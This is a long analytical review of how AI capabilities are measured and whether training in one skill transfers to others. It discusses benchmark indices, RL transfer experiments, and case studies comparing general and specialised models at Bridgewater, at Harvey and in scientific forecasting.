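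The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities, and that they chose one for simplicity. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any questions.

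By their estimates, the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other on the original scale. The best score was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap between first and tenth place amounted to less than five months of progress.

### Whether a point on the scale means anything

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

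The ECI's equal units come from its S-shaped curve. With the standard curve, three models that score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark have capabilities of 0, 1 and 2, which are evenly spaced. The Cauchy curve, which is also symmetrical and S-shaped but approaches 0% and 100% more slowly, turns the same scores into 0, 0.88 and 2.53, so the second step is nearly twice the first. Both curves put the models in the same order. Without a reason to believe that every benchmark follows one particular curve, the scores establish only that order, not the distances between the models.

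Time horizons have a true zero and a natural unit, but treating them as amounts of capability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined.

The objection matters most for claims about speed. Ho and colleagues found that the rate at which the best models' scores rise almost doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Lewis suggests that the tests may be partly responsible. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and long reasoning appeared around then, and on average they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. Designers target tasks that current models do poorly on, so the tests change as the models do. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, and the arrival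 of reasoning models in the same year could have caused a real acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra ECI point raises the productivity of AI research by about 9%. This estimate has the same problem, since a point may be worth more in one part of the scale than in another, and so does Anthropic's use of an ECI trend in its risk assessment. Comparing the order of models is safer. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple ranking, so the broad ordering doesn't depend on the choice of curve. The agreement between benchmarks doesn't depend on it either, because Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 uses only ranks.

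### One deep ability or many separate ones

A general factor is a pattern in scores, and several causes could produce it. Burnham describes two possibilities. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. They rise together because developers pay to improve them all for customers who want models that can do everything.

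Benchmark scores look almost the same in the deep and contingent worlds. Suppose that in the deep world a model's score on each test is its underlying ability plus a part specific to the test, and that in the contingent world it is the amount the developer spent on each skill plus a part specific to the test. If rich developers spend more on every skill than poor ones, spending varies between models exactly as ability would, so the correlations, eigenvalues and general factor are identical. The worlds differ only when a developer spends extra on mathematics alone, which also improves programming in the deep world but not in the contingent one.

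Krakauer mentions another possibility, which the psychologist Godfrey Thomson described for human intelligence in 1916, that tests may draw on overlapping sets of many small skills. Suppose there are 125 independent skills of equal importance and each test uses a random 100 of them. Two tests then share about 80 skills, and their scores correlate at about 0.8. A general factor appears even though nobody in this example has a general ability. Training would have an intermediate effect, because practice for one test improves most of the skills that another test uses.

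In the earlier example of training budgets, the transfer rate is close to 1 in the deep world and 0 in the contingent one. AlphaGo is an example of the contingent case, because its skill at Go was useless for anything else. Early language models are an example of the deep case, because they learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at one language task after another.

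Burnham takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not by itself make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. But developers might buy the same data in a deep world if training on accounting tasks, for example, improved a model's general reasoning. The second component is also much smaller than the first, so it fits a world with a lot of transfer and some specialisation.

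The link between model size and scores is also inconclusive. Larger models may do better at everything because of an underlying general ability that grows with size, or because their developers can usually also afford more data on every subject.

Burnham suggests looking for an unusual test that developers haven't trained for and checking whether it follows the general factor. In a deep world, it should. This is hard to check because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. People also pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so the unusual tests that become well known are not a fair sample.

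The study by Haznitrama and colleagues comes close to such a test. They adapted three tasks that psychologists use on people, covering abstract patterns, a search for hidden tokens, and card sorting under rules that change without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tasks had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks, which supports the idea of a broad ability. But one version of the abstract pattern test, which uses pictures, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. Many of the models read images badly, which may explain the low correlation. Ten models are also too few for much confidence in either figure.

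How much general capability matters for danger depends on whether the correlation between benchmark scores is deep or contingent. If it is deep, a developer who wants a better programmer and scientist will also get a better hacker, and can't easily avoid this. If it is contingent, a developer could decline to pay for hacking skill, but a criminal with an open-weight model could pay to train only that skill. Economic forecasts also depend on the answer, because in the contingent case improvements on each task have to be paid for separately, so broad progress lasts only as long as investors keep paying. To find out which is true, researchers have to train a model on one skill and measure what happens to the others.

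## Experiments on whether training in one skill improves others

In a training experiment, researchers take two copies of a model, train only one of them on a skill such as mathematics, and give both the same tests in law or programming. The copies have the same size, earlier training data and developer, so any reliable difference between their results comes from the mathematics training. Correlations between benchmark scores can't isolate a single cause in this way, so they fit both the "deep" and the "contingent" readings.

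Evidence that training in one skill improves others has to come from tests outside the training environment. Developers usually set aside some tasks of the kind they train on for testing, but a model can do well on these by learning quirks of the environment. Surge AI, which builds such environments, points out that the tasks it sets aside use the same tools and grading software as the training tasks. A model that has learned how one shop's order database works can answer new questions about that shop's orders but may be no better at anything else.

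### Training on mathematics

Most of these experiments use one of two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate written solutions to problems. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts the problems itself, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn rewards more likely.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved in other fields. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning (RL) for one and imitation for another. RL raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 56% and its programming score from 30% to 41%, while its instruction-following score hardly changed. Imitation raised the competition score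 almost as much, to 52%, but the programming score fell to 22% and the instruction-following score fell from 69% to 42%.

A second study reproduced only some of the gains from RL. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train the same Qwen base model on problems from the same collection. Its programming score rose again, from 29% to 35%, but its score for following instructions fell from 66% to 60%. They also trained Google's Gemma 3 on the same problems. On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse. For example, Qwen's score for using tools fell from 31% to 23%, while Gemma's rose from 43% to 53%.

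Some of the apparent transfer may only be practice at answering in the right format. On a planning test, Huan and colleagues report that scores rose from 11% to 65% after training, while Cheng and colleagues report a rise from 54% to 66%. The trained models scored almost the same, so the large difference in gains comes from how each group measured the untrained model. A base model can often solve a problem but doesn't give its answer in the format the test requires.

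Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by the strategies a model prefers. They compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, although about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original 16. In a simplified version of their mathematical model, if training on one problem multiplies the odds of choosing strategy A over strategy B by k, it multiplies those odds on another task by

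k^c

where c measures how similar the two tasks look to the model. Suppose training raises the use of A on a mathematics problem from 50% to 90%, so that k is 9. On another task with a c of 0.5, the odds triple and the use of A rises from 50% to 75%. If that task needs A, the model succeeds more often. If it needs B, the success rate drops from 50% to 25%. Similarity between tasks can therefore make training on one of them harmful to the other.

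The most discouraging results come from *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which compared 18 RL-trained models with the models they came from. On average, the RL-trained models were 2.87 percentage points more accurate in the fields they had been trained on and 3.19 points less accurate elsewhere. The group also trained copies of a small model, each on 40,000 problems in mathematics, programming or knowledge-based subjects. Training in mathematics improved programming and vice versa, but neither helped much with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-based subjects did improve mathematics and programming.

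That asymmetry may come from the models' pretraining data. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) applied RL in six fields and found that performance in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining data, improved readily even when the training was in another field. If RL partly brings out what a model has already learned, a failure to transfer to law may mean that the model learned too little law in pretraining.

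### Training agents in simulated workplaces and games

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) report better results in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*. CoreCraft simulates the customer-support department of an online computer-parts shop, with more than 2,500 customers, orders, products and other records, and 23 tools for handling them. Experts wrote the tasks and a grading checklist for each. The group trained GLM 4.6, a large open-weight model, on 1,000 tasks, going through them once. The model's pass rate on 150 new tasks from the same shop rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

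The model also improved on outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 91.0% to 95.5% on a test of making several software calls at once, from 68.7% to 76.1% on a test of retail customer service, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks. The retail test resembles the training, but Toolathlon includes jobs such as managing server software and grading students' assignments. The model passed 19 Toolathlon tasks on all three attempts, up from 10.

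Mehta and colleagues, who work for CoreCraft's maker, Surge AI, attribute the gains to the environment's realism. They didn't train another copy of the model on cruder tasks, so any practice with tools might have helped as much. In a second experiment, Surge AI trained a Qwen model on a different set of office tasks. The model gained 17.3 points on new tasks of the same kind and between 3.5 and 9.6 points on the same three outside benchmarks. The largest outside gain was on Toolathlon, which shares its name with the training collection and probably resembles it most.

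Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found much weaker transfer in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* when they trained small Qwen models in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. The environments included online shopping, web search, household chores and a crafting game. The models gained 15 to 79 points in the environment they trained in, but only about 3.4 points on average in the others.

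The average combines large gains and large losses. Training in web search raised the larger model's shopping score from 29 to 47, because it learned to search for the important details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, cut the shopping score from 29 to 10. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that agents perform better in unfamiliar fields after training in environments that describe their state in rich detail and require more planning.

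Training on a second task caused less forgetting than Goldfeder and colleagues' worry about competing tasks would suggest. When Xi and colleagues also trained the shopping model on the crafting game, its shopping score barely changed, and it scored slightly higher at crafting than a model trained only on that game (82.5 against 80.9). One model can therefore become good at several jobs even when practice at one does little for the others, provided someone pays to train it on each job.

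### Learning from experience

A model might also adapt to a new task while doing it, without any change to its parameters. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) tests this with series of games that share a hidden rule. In one series, the player must find a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answer is always 137 or 793. A good player starts by halving the range, notices after a few rounds that the same answers recur, and then guesses them first. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to do this. In one game with a larger range, Gemini's output correctly stated that the previous nine answers lay between 1,461 and 2,278, but its first guess in the next round was 5,365.

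The group trained Qwen3-8B on whole series of ten games, rewarding it for its total score. On average it scored 99% more than the untrained model when the hidden rules were ones it had trained on, 55% more with new rules in familiar games, and 14% more in games it had never played. The last figure is only weak evidence that the model had learned how to learn. For example, when number guessing was left out of its training, the model still did worse at it in the last round than in the first, though it declined less than the untrained model did.

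Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported on a harder test, EBR-bench. Models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, and can keep notes between games. The part of the game that the benchmark covers takes an experienced person two to four hours. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 games and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21 objectives. Newer models beat older ones only because they started better. The models also kept choosing similar decks of cards instead of using the practice games to try others.

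Later models have done better. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting after ten games than after two, and other leading models gained two or three. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have averaged above the median person in Epoch AI's comparison group. Astra's first results relied on a card that bypasses much of the strategy, so Epoch AI has banned that card from the standard test. The true gains from practice may be larger, because an outside audit found that the note-taking set-up holds the models back.

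Even the July result depended on the task. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, also from July 2026, gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, software, office work and other fields. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved steadily on these tasks, perhaps because they could test their work locally and submit it for grading along the way. The paper plots each agent's best score so far, which can't fall and would rise through lucky guesses alone. But agents that kept their experience did better than agents that restarted, which luck wouldn't explain. Among leading models released since September 2025, learning speed doubled about every three months.

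### Reed's argument about automated AI research

AI companies hope that AI systems will take over AI research and quickly make their successors better at everything. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may automate this research but doubts that general superintelligence would soon follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects automated researchers confined to a data centre to produce models that score ever higher on tests but improve much less at jobs outside it.

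Reed's first premise is that systems get good at what they practise. Programming is unusual because the internet contains the work itself, as code. For negotiating or running a company, it contains mostly advice and commentary, and Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. More efficient learning wouldn't help, because even a system that needed a thousandth of the data would lack examples of the work to learn from.

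Reed also thinks simulation can't fill the gap. An AI researcher that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether its simulation of that job rewards the right things. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on one well-known benchmark. For products, the missing information is what millions of customers will choose, which nobody knows until they choose. He concludes that AI has to spread through the economy before it can become superhuman at most jobs.

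The best reply is that a system doesn't need to practise every job in advance if it can learn new ones quickly. Researchers can measure learning speed by giving a model an unfamiliar game or tool and counting how many attempts it needs. The recent gains on EBR-bench are progress in this ability. Reed anticipates the reply and asks how an isolated laboratory could know which way of learning suits real problems. The fall from 99% to 14% in LatentGym suggests he is right to ask, since a model can become much better at adapting to familiar games but only a little better at adapting to others.

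But AI companies aren't isolated. A reader who commented on Reed's essay expects them to start with industries where deployment is easy and use the feedback to make their models more general. The reader accepts Reed's claim that progress needs deployment, but not his expectation that it will be slow. A system that could learn to negotiate from ten real negotiations might get those ten within a week.

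### How much transfer each side needs

Dividing the average gain on other tests by the gain on the trained kind of task gives a rough transfer rate for each experiment.

| Experiment | Gain on the trained kind of task (points) | Average gain on other tests (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues, GLM 4.6 | 11.4 | 5.2 | 45% |
| Surge AI, Qwen3.5 | 17.3 | 6.1 | 35% |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3 | 12.1 | 3.4 | 28% |
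| Xi and colleagues, larger model | 41.5 | 3.4 | 8% |
| Xi and colleagues, smaller model | 50.7 | 3.3 | 7% |
| Hu and colleagues, 18 models | 2.9 | −3.2 | Negative |

The ratios are crude, because a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another. Much of the 28% comes from one reading comprehension test, on which the untrained model scored only 12%. Without that test, the ratio is 4%.

All of these ratios are far below the 100% expected if an ability is purely deep. Some of the mathematics results fit the 0% expected if abilities are purely contingent, but the CoreCraft result doesn't. The case for general models can hold with much less than 100% transfer. In the earlier example with 100 tasks, a generalist with a transfer rate of 7% overtakes a specialist if its training budget is about 13 times as large. At a rate of 45%, the required multiple falls to 2.2. The case for specialists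 holds only if transfer is close to zero or negative across most pairs of tasks, or if specialists have budgets nearly as large as the generalist's.

Reed's argument requires almost no transfer from skills that a laboratory can measure to skills that it can't. If automated research multiplied useful training on measurable tasks by 100, a transfer rate of 7% would give every other skill the equivalent of seven times the original training. Reed could answer that the rate would fall as models increasingly exploited the tests. These experiments were too short to check that, because Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps and Mehta and colleagues went through their tasks once.

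The experiments also start with pretrained models, so they leave out whatever transfer took place during pretraining. Every outside benchmark produces a score, so none can measure the skills that Reed considers unmeasurable. A better test of his argument would be to train copies of a leading model on increasing amounts of AI research and then have employers judge their work in unrelated jobs.

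## Direct comparisons of general and specialised systems at work and in science

Few employers can run a training experiment, so they choose between the best general model on sale and a system built for their own field. Comparing the two shows which did a job better on a given date, but it can't isolate the effect of specialisation because they usually also differ in size, price, age and training data. In several well-known cases, the specialised system's lead didn't last long.

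### Specialised systems that general models overtook

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) describe in *BloombergGPT* how they assembled about 363 billion tokens (pieces of words) of financial text, much of it from Bloomberg's own archives, and 345 billion tokens of general text. The model beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) report in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* that GPT-4 answered 76% of questions correctly on a test of multi-step arithmetic with company reports, against 43% for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out names in financial agreements. GPT-4 had broader training, but it almost certainly also had a training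 budget many times larger.

OpenAI later outperformed one of its own specialised systems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of the o1 model with extra training in programming and a strategy that engineers designed by hand for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs. It scored 213 points, near the middle of the human field. The later model o3 scored 396 under the same submission limit without the hand-designed strategy, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. On some problems, o3 wrote a slow, simple program to check the output of its fast one, a technique it had learned in training. OpenAI had also trained o3 on programming, so the result is stronger evidence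 against hand-designed strategies than against training in a particular field.

General models also caught up with specialised systems in mathematics contests. In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think both scored 35, enough for gold, writing ordinary prose within the contest's time limit. OpenAI described its model as a general-purpose reasoner. Google's entry was a little more specialised, because Gemini had been given a collection of good solutions and some tips on olympiad problems. Aristotle, a specialised system from the start-up Harmonic that writes formal proofs, also solved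 five of the six problems that year, so the general models had not surpassed every specialised system.

These cases are a biased sample, because people like to retell the story of a specialist that lost.

### Research mathematics in 2026

Contest problems have known solutions, but by late 2026 general models were also helping to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a collection of research-level problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. The model isn't specialised for mathematics, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first on a test of business workflows, with 69%, when OpenAI released it in September. Fable 5.2, which produced the checkable proof of Fermat's last theorem, is also a general model.

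It is harder to say how general the system that proved the Riemann hypothesis was, because Claude is the name of a family of general models, and Alpöge, who worked with it on the proof, is a research mathematician.

The results show that a system can do research mathematics and still do other kinds of work. Its mathematical skill may not have come from general training alone, because the developers may have added extra training in mathematics. Mathematics may also suit language models unusually well, because people write it down, publish most of it, and can often check an answer by computer.

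### Bridgewater's document filter

Investors at the hedge fund Bridgewater receive far more news, research and email than they can read. They are good at spotting what matters but bad at explaining how they do it. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) describes how Bridgewater's AI laboratory used the start-up's training service to train a model to copy that judgement.

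The laboratory tested models on six tasks. In three, the models judged relevance: whether an article would interest a senior investor, whether a central bank document signalled the direction of interest rates, and whether a research document helped to answer an investor's question. In one example, an article about share prices falling after Donald Trump threatened tariffs on China counted as relevant, but one about his claim to Greenland did not. In the other three tasks, the models had to separate new analysis from boilerplate.

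Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% when the prompt only stated the task. Instructions from Bridgewater's experts raised the average to the mid-70s, partly by adding a category for articles that are relevant but uninteresting, such as news of a small company's share offering. Automatic prompt optimisation did not raise it further. The best frontier model reached 78.2%, just short of the 80% that investors wanted before they would trust a system in daily work.

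Bridgewater then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, which raised its score from 44.8% to 84.7%. The fine-tuned model made 29.8% fewer errors than the best frontier model, with an error rate of 15.3% versus 21.8%. Running it cost 13.8 times less per task.

Outside contractors without investment expertise wrote the first training labels, and many were wrong. Having experts redo them all would have been expensive, so the laboratory trained a model on the faulty labels and then tested it on the same documents. Where the model's answer differed from the label, either the label was wrong or the document was hard to judge. Bridgewater's experts reviewed only those cases.

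Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the fund's own version of the report, credits the success to its investors' private labels. Both versions say that models trained on the contractors' labels did poorly, but neither gives a score for the final training method with uncorrected labels. Without that score, readers cannot tell how much of Qwen's 39.9-point gain came from expert judgement rather than ordinary practice at the task.

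The training method also mattered. A standard form of reinforcement learning brought Qwen to 73.5% accuracy, still below the best frontier model. Bridgewater then trained on one task per batch, taking the tasks in turn instead of mixing them, adopted a different training formula, and penalised the model for drifting too far from a "teacher", its own best earlier version. Removing any one of these three changes cut accuracy to between 72% and 75%. A rival with the same private labels but a less careful method would have done worse than a general model.

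Accuracy in this test means agreement with Bridgewater's investors, not profitable investments. The fine-tuned model was trained on examples of their judgement, while the frontier models were given only written instructions. The comparison is fair for Bridgewater, which wants a filter that agrees with its staff, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model understands finance better.

Both companies also have an interest in the result, as The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out, and no outsider has repeated the test. According to the report, GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2, the only other GPT model it names, and was only marginally more accurate. This suggests that performance on the task doesn't improve much with general capability. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 came out months later, and a model would need only two more correct answers per hundred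 than the June leader to pass the investors' 80% threshold.

The saving on inference does not include the cost of labelling and training. Suppose these cost $200,000 and a frontier model costs 2 cents per document. The fine-tuned model then saves about 1.9 cents per document, so Bridgewater would have to filter about 10.5 million documents to recover the money through lower running costs alone.

### Harvey's legal models

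Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, has seen general models overtake its specialised ones. When it introduced its BigLaw Bench test in 2024, Harvey reported that its proprietary models completed 74% of an expert-quality piece of work, more than any leading general model. By May 2025, seven models had outperformed this original system when built into Harvey's software (Harvey, 2025). Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that the scores of general models without Harvey's additions rose from about 60% to 90%.

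Harvey then released a harder test, the Legal Agent Benchmark, with 1,250 tasks such as reviewing the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. A system passes a task only if its work meets every criterion on a list written by legal experts. In June 2026, Harvey and Fireworks, a company that trains and hosts open-weight models, published results on 100 of the tasks.

| System | Tasks passed out of 100 | Cost of the whole run |
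|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | $75 |
| Kimi K2.6, fine-tuned on legal tasks | 15 | $84 |
| GLM 5.1 | 12 | $121 |
| GLM 5.1, with Claude Opus 4.7 as adviser | 18 | $368 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | $560 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | $954 |

The companies trained Kimi by running it on legal tasks and having it imitate its own attempts that met the criteria. It then passed one more task than Opus 4.7 at about an eleventh of the cost, though a gap of one task in a hundred is too small to establish which model was better.

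The parity was already out of date when the results appeared. Six days earlier, Harvey (2026) had announced that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 10.4% of its benchmark, up from 7.1% for Opus 4.7. Those percentages come from a different set of tasks, so they are not directly comparable with Kimi's 15. If Opus 4.8 had improved by the same proportion on the 100 tasks, it would have passed about 20. In *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*, the Arabic version of their *Financial Times* column, Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026) see this as typical, since specialised models claimed to match the frontier have often matched only the previous generation.

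Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reports that a fine-tuned GLM-5.1 met 91.3% of individual criteria, more than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, but passed 12.6% of tasks outright, second to Opus 4.8. In August, Harvey followed that model with Tenet, which it trained from the open-weight Kimi K3 on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. Fireworks reports that Tenet passed 19.7% of unseen tasks, again placing second, while Kimi K3 without this training passed 10.8% at almost the same cost per task.

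Tenet also improved on other companies' tests, which were not part of its training. Its score on contract negotiation rose from 49.3% to 55.5%. On a test of corporate law, Tenet scored 74.0% in Harvey's own software harness, where Kimi K3 without Harvey's training scored 67.5%. Kimi K3's published score is 58.8%, so the harness accounts for 8.7 points of the apparent gain and training for 6.5. Thomson Reuters likewise reports that its specialised model improved at abilities the training didn't target, which fits the moderate transfer in the CoreCraft experiment.

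General models had improved again by November. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, an independent run of Harvey's benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon passed 27.1% of tasks and Muse Spark Open passed 25%. The results didn't include Tenet, and Vals AI had revised the test since August. Kimi K3 scored 12.9% on the revised version, so if Tenet kept its lead of nearly nine points over Kimi, it would score about 22% and rank sixth.

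General capability poorly predicts the rest of that ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16.3%, while Fable 5.2, the leader on Artificial Analysis' overall index, passed only 5%. Ignorance of law is unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's score, since two earlier Fable models came first and second in October, with almost 89%, on the shorter legal reasoning questions in Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) had also ranked Fable 5 first, with 14.2%, on its own version of the long legal tasks, which used a different harness and judge.

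Strict marking magnifies small differences. Harvey's benchmark has about 60 criteria per task. If a model met each one independently with probability p, it would pass the whole task with probability

p^60

which is 10% when p is 96.3% and under 4% when p is 94.6%. These are the rates at which Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra met individual criteria. Both models pass more tasks than the formula predicts, because failures cluster in the same pieces of work, but a gap of 1.7 points still becomes one of nearly 11. A law firm that has a partner correct every document would hardly notice the first gap, while one that sends documents straight to clients would care about the second.

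### Invoices and audits

The most capable models sometimes perform worst. In the World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026), Rui Yang Teo describes a system of AI agents for a company that processes more than $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. Teo and a co-author at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested four combinations of models on the same 44 invoices. The premium combination resolved 91% of them without human help, a budget combination resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved 100%.

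Every failure came from checking for duplicates, which required the agent to weigh five competing rules. Teo reports that the strongest model hedged on borderline matches that weaker models flagged. Pairing the strongest model with a cheaper document reader used about 68% more computation per invoice, because the model had to clean up messy text first.

The premium combination failed on four invoices that the mid-priced one resolved. If the two were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same one one time in eight, so luck could easily explain the ranking. Teo warns that the sample is small. All the models were general, so the test compared capability and price rather than specialisation. Its finding about matching components is more useful than its ranking.

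A larger experiment suggests that many invoices are too easy for more capable models to do noticeably better than small ones. Across 1,980 test runs, *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini, a cheap older model, matched invoices successfully 99.3% of the time, and that open-weight models with 32 billion parameters did equally well.

Ordinary software can beat both general and specialised models. *Priced, not passed* (2026) set AI agents to find errors in Brazilian accounts and measured the money lost to missed errors and false alarms. A program that reads scanned pages and applies fixed rules did better than every agent. The cheapest arrangement used a vision model to transcribe the pages and fixed rules to judge them. Fine-tuning failed because the trained models produced perfectly formatted reports that contained no findings of their own.

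The agents' one apparent advantage came when the wording of the documents differed from the rules' keyword lists. The text-reading agent then saved about 7,500 reais more than the rules did, mostly because the rules couldn't parse one date format, which a programmer could presumably fix. On errors in reworded text, the agent found 20 of 45 and was no cheaper than the rules.

### Proteins and weather

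Specialised models still lead where the data aren't mainly text. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the position of each atom in a protein from the protein's amino acid sequence. It compares the sequence with related ones from other species, because two positions that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded protein (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory over decades, whereas training a language model on papers about proteins gives it no practice at predicting atomic positions. AlphaFold's design also directly represents the distances between pairs of amino acids.

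GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, uses the current state of the atmosphere and its state six hours earlier to predict the next six hours. It then uses its own predictions as input to forecast further ahead. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, trained it on 39 years of weather records. GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

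A language model could not practically write out a forecast in GraphCast's format because the output is too large. GraphCast represents the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of about 1.04 million points, or some 236 million numbers for every six-hour step. At three tokens per number and 100 tokens a second, a language model would need about 82 days to write out one step. It could instead run GraphCast and explain the forecast, but the forecasting skill would still come from GraphCast.

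Broad training can also help within these fields. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model for the Earth system*, trained the model Aurora on more than a million hours of varied atmospheric data, then fine-tuned it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of cyclones. It outperformed existing operational forecasts on all three. Aurora is more general than a model that only forecasts waves, though still more specialised than a language model.

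### Robots

Robots are harder to classify because they need both knowledge of the world and fast motor control. Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks, with practice beforehand. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 test episodes.

Comparing that 61% with the success rate that a robotics company reports for its own model would mean little. A specialised model that picks up one kind of car part 90% of the time in a real factory has a narrower task, but it works where lighting varies and grippers wear out. A simulator leaves out many such problems, although it may add others if it models friction or contact incorrectly. The tests may also differ in how much practice they allow, their time limits and whether a half-finished job counts as success.

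The comparison is hard to interpret because the language model may not be working alone. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already-trained controller. Today's frontier models can't control a humanoid without one, so a humanoid's score partly reflects the specialised system that handles movement.

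Developers in turn use general models to build specialised ones for robots. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) at the company Physical Intelligence built the model π0 from a general model of images and text, then trained it on about 10,000 hours of robot movements. A fair comparison would give a language model and a model like π0 the same robot, tasks, practice and low-level controller, and test both on jobs neither had seen.

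### What predicts the winner

Private data helped Bridgewater, whereas Harvey trained its models without any customer data and general models overtook them. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor think Bridgewater's lead may last longer because an outside company can't train on judgements it never sees. They also note that AI companies now hire professionals to supply this sort of expertise, which could teach general models how investors usually think, though not how Bridgewater's investors do.

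Having private data isn't enough reason to train a specialised model. As the law firm CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026) notes, a company can instead look up the relevant documents and add them to a general model's prompt. This works for a price list or a contract, which are already in writing. It works less well for a sense of what is interesting, which is hard to write down. Bridgewater's experts tried and got no further than 78%. Very large archives are another exception. Harvey and a partner trained a small model on a simulated law firm's files, about 100 million tokens, so that it no longer had to search them from scratch for each question. The model was competitive with leading general models at a tenth of the cost per query.

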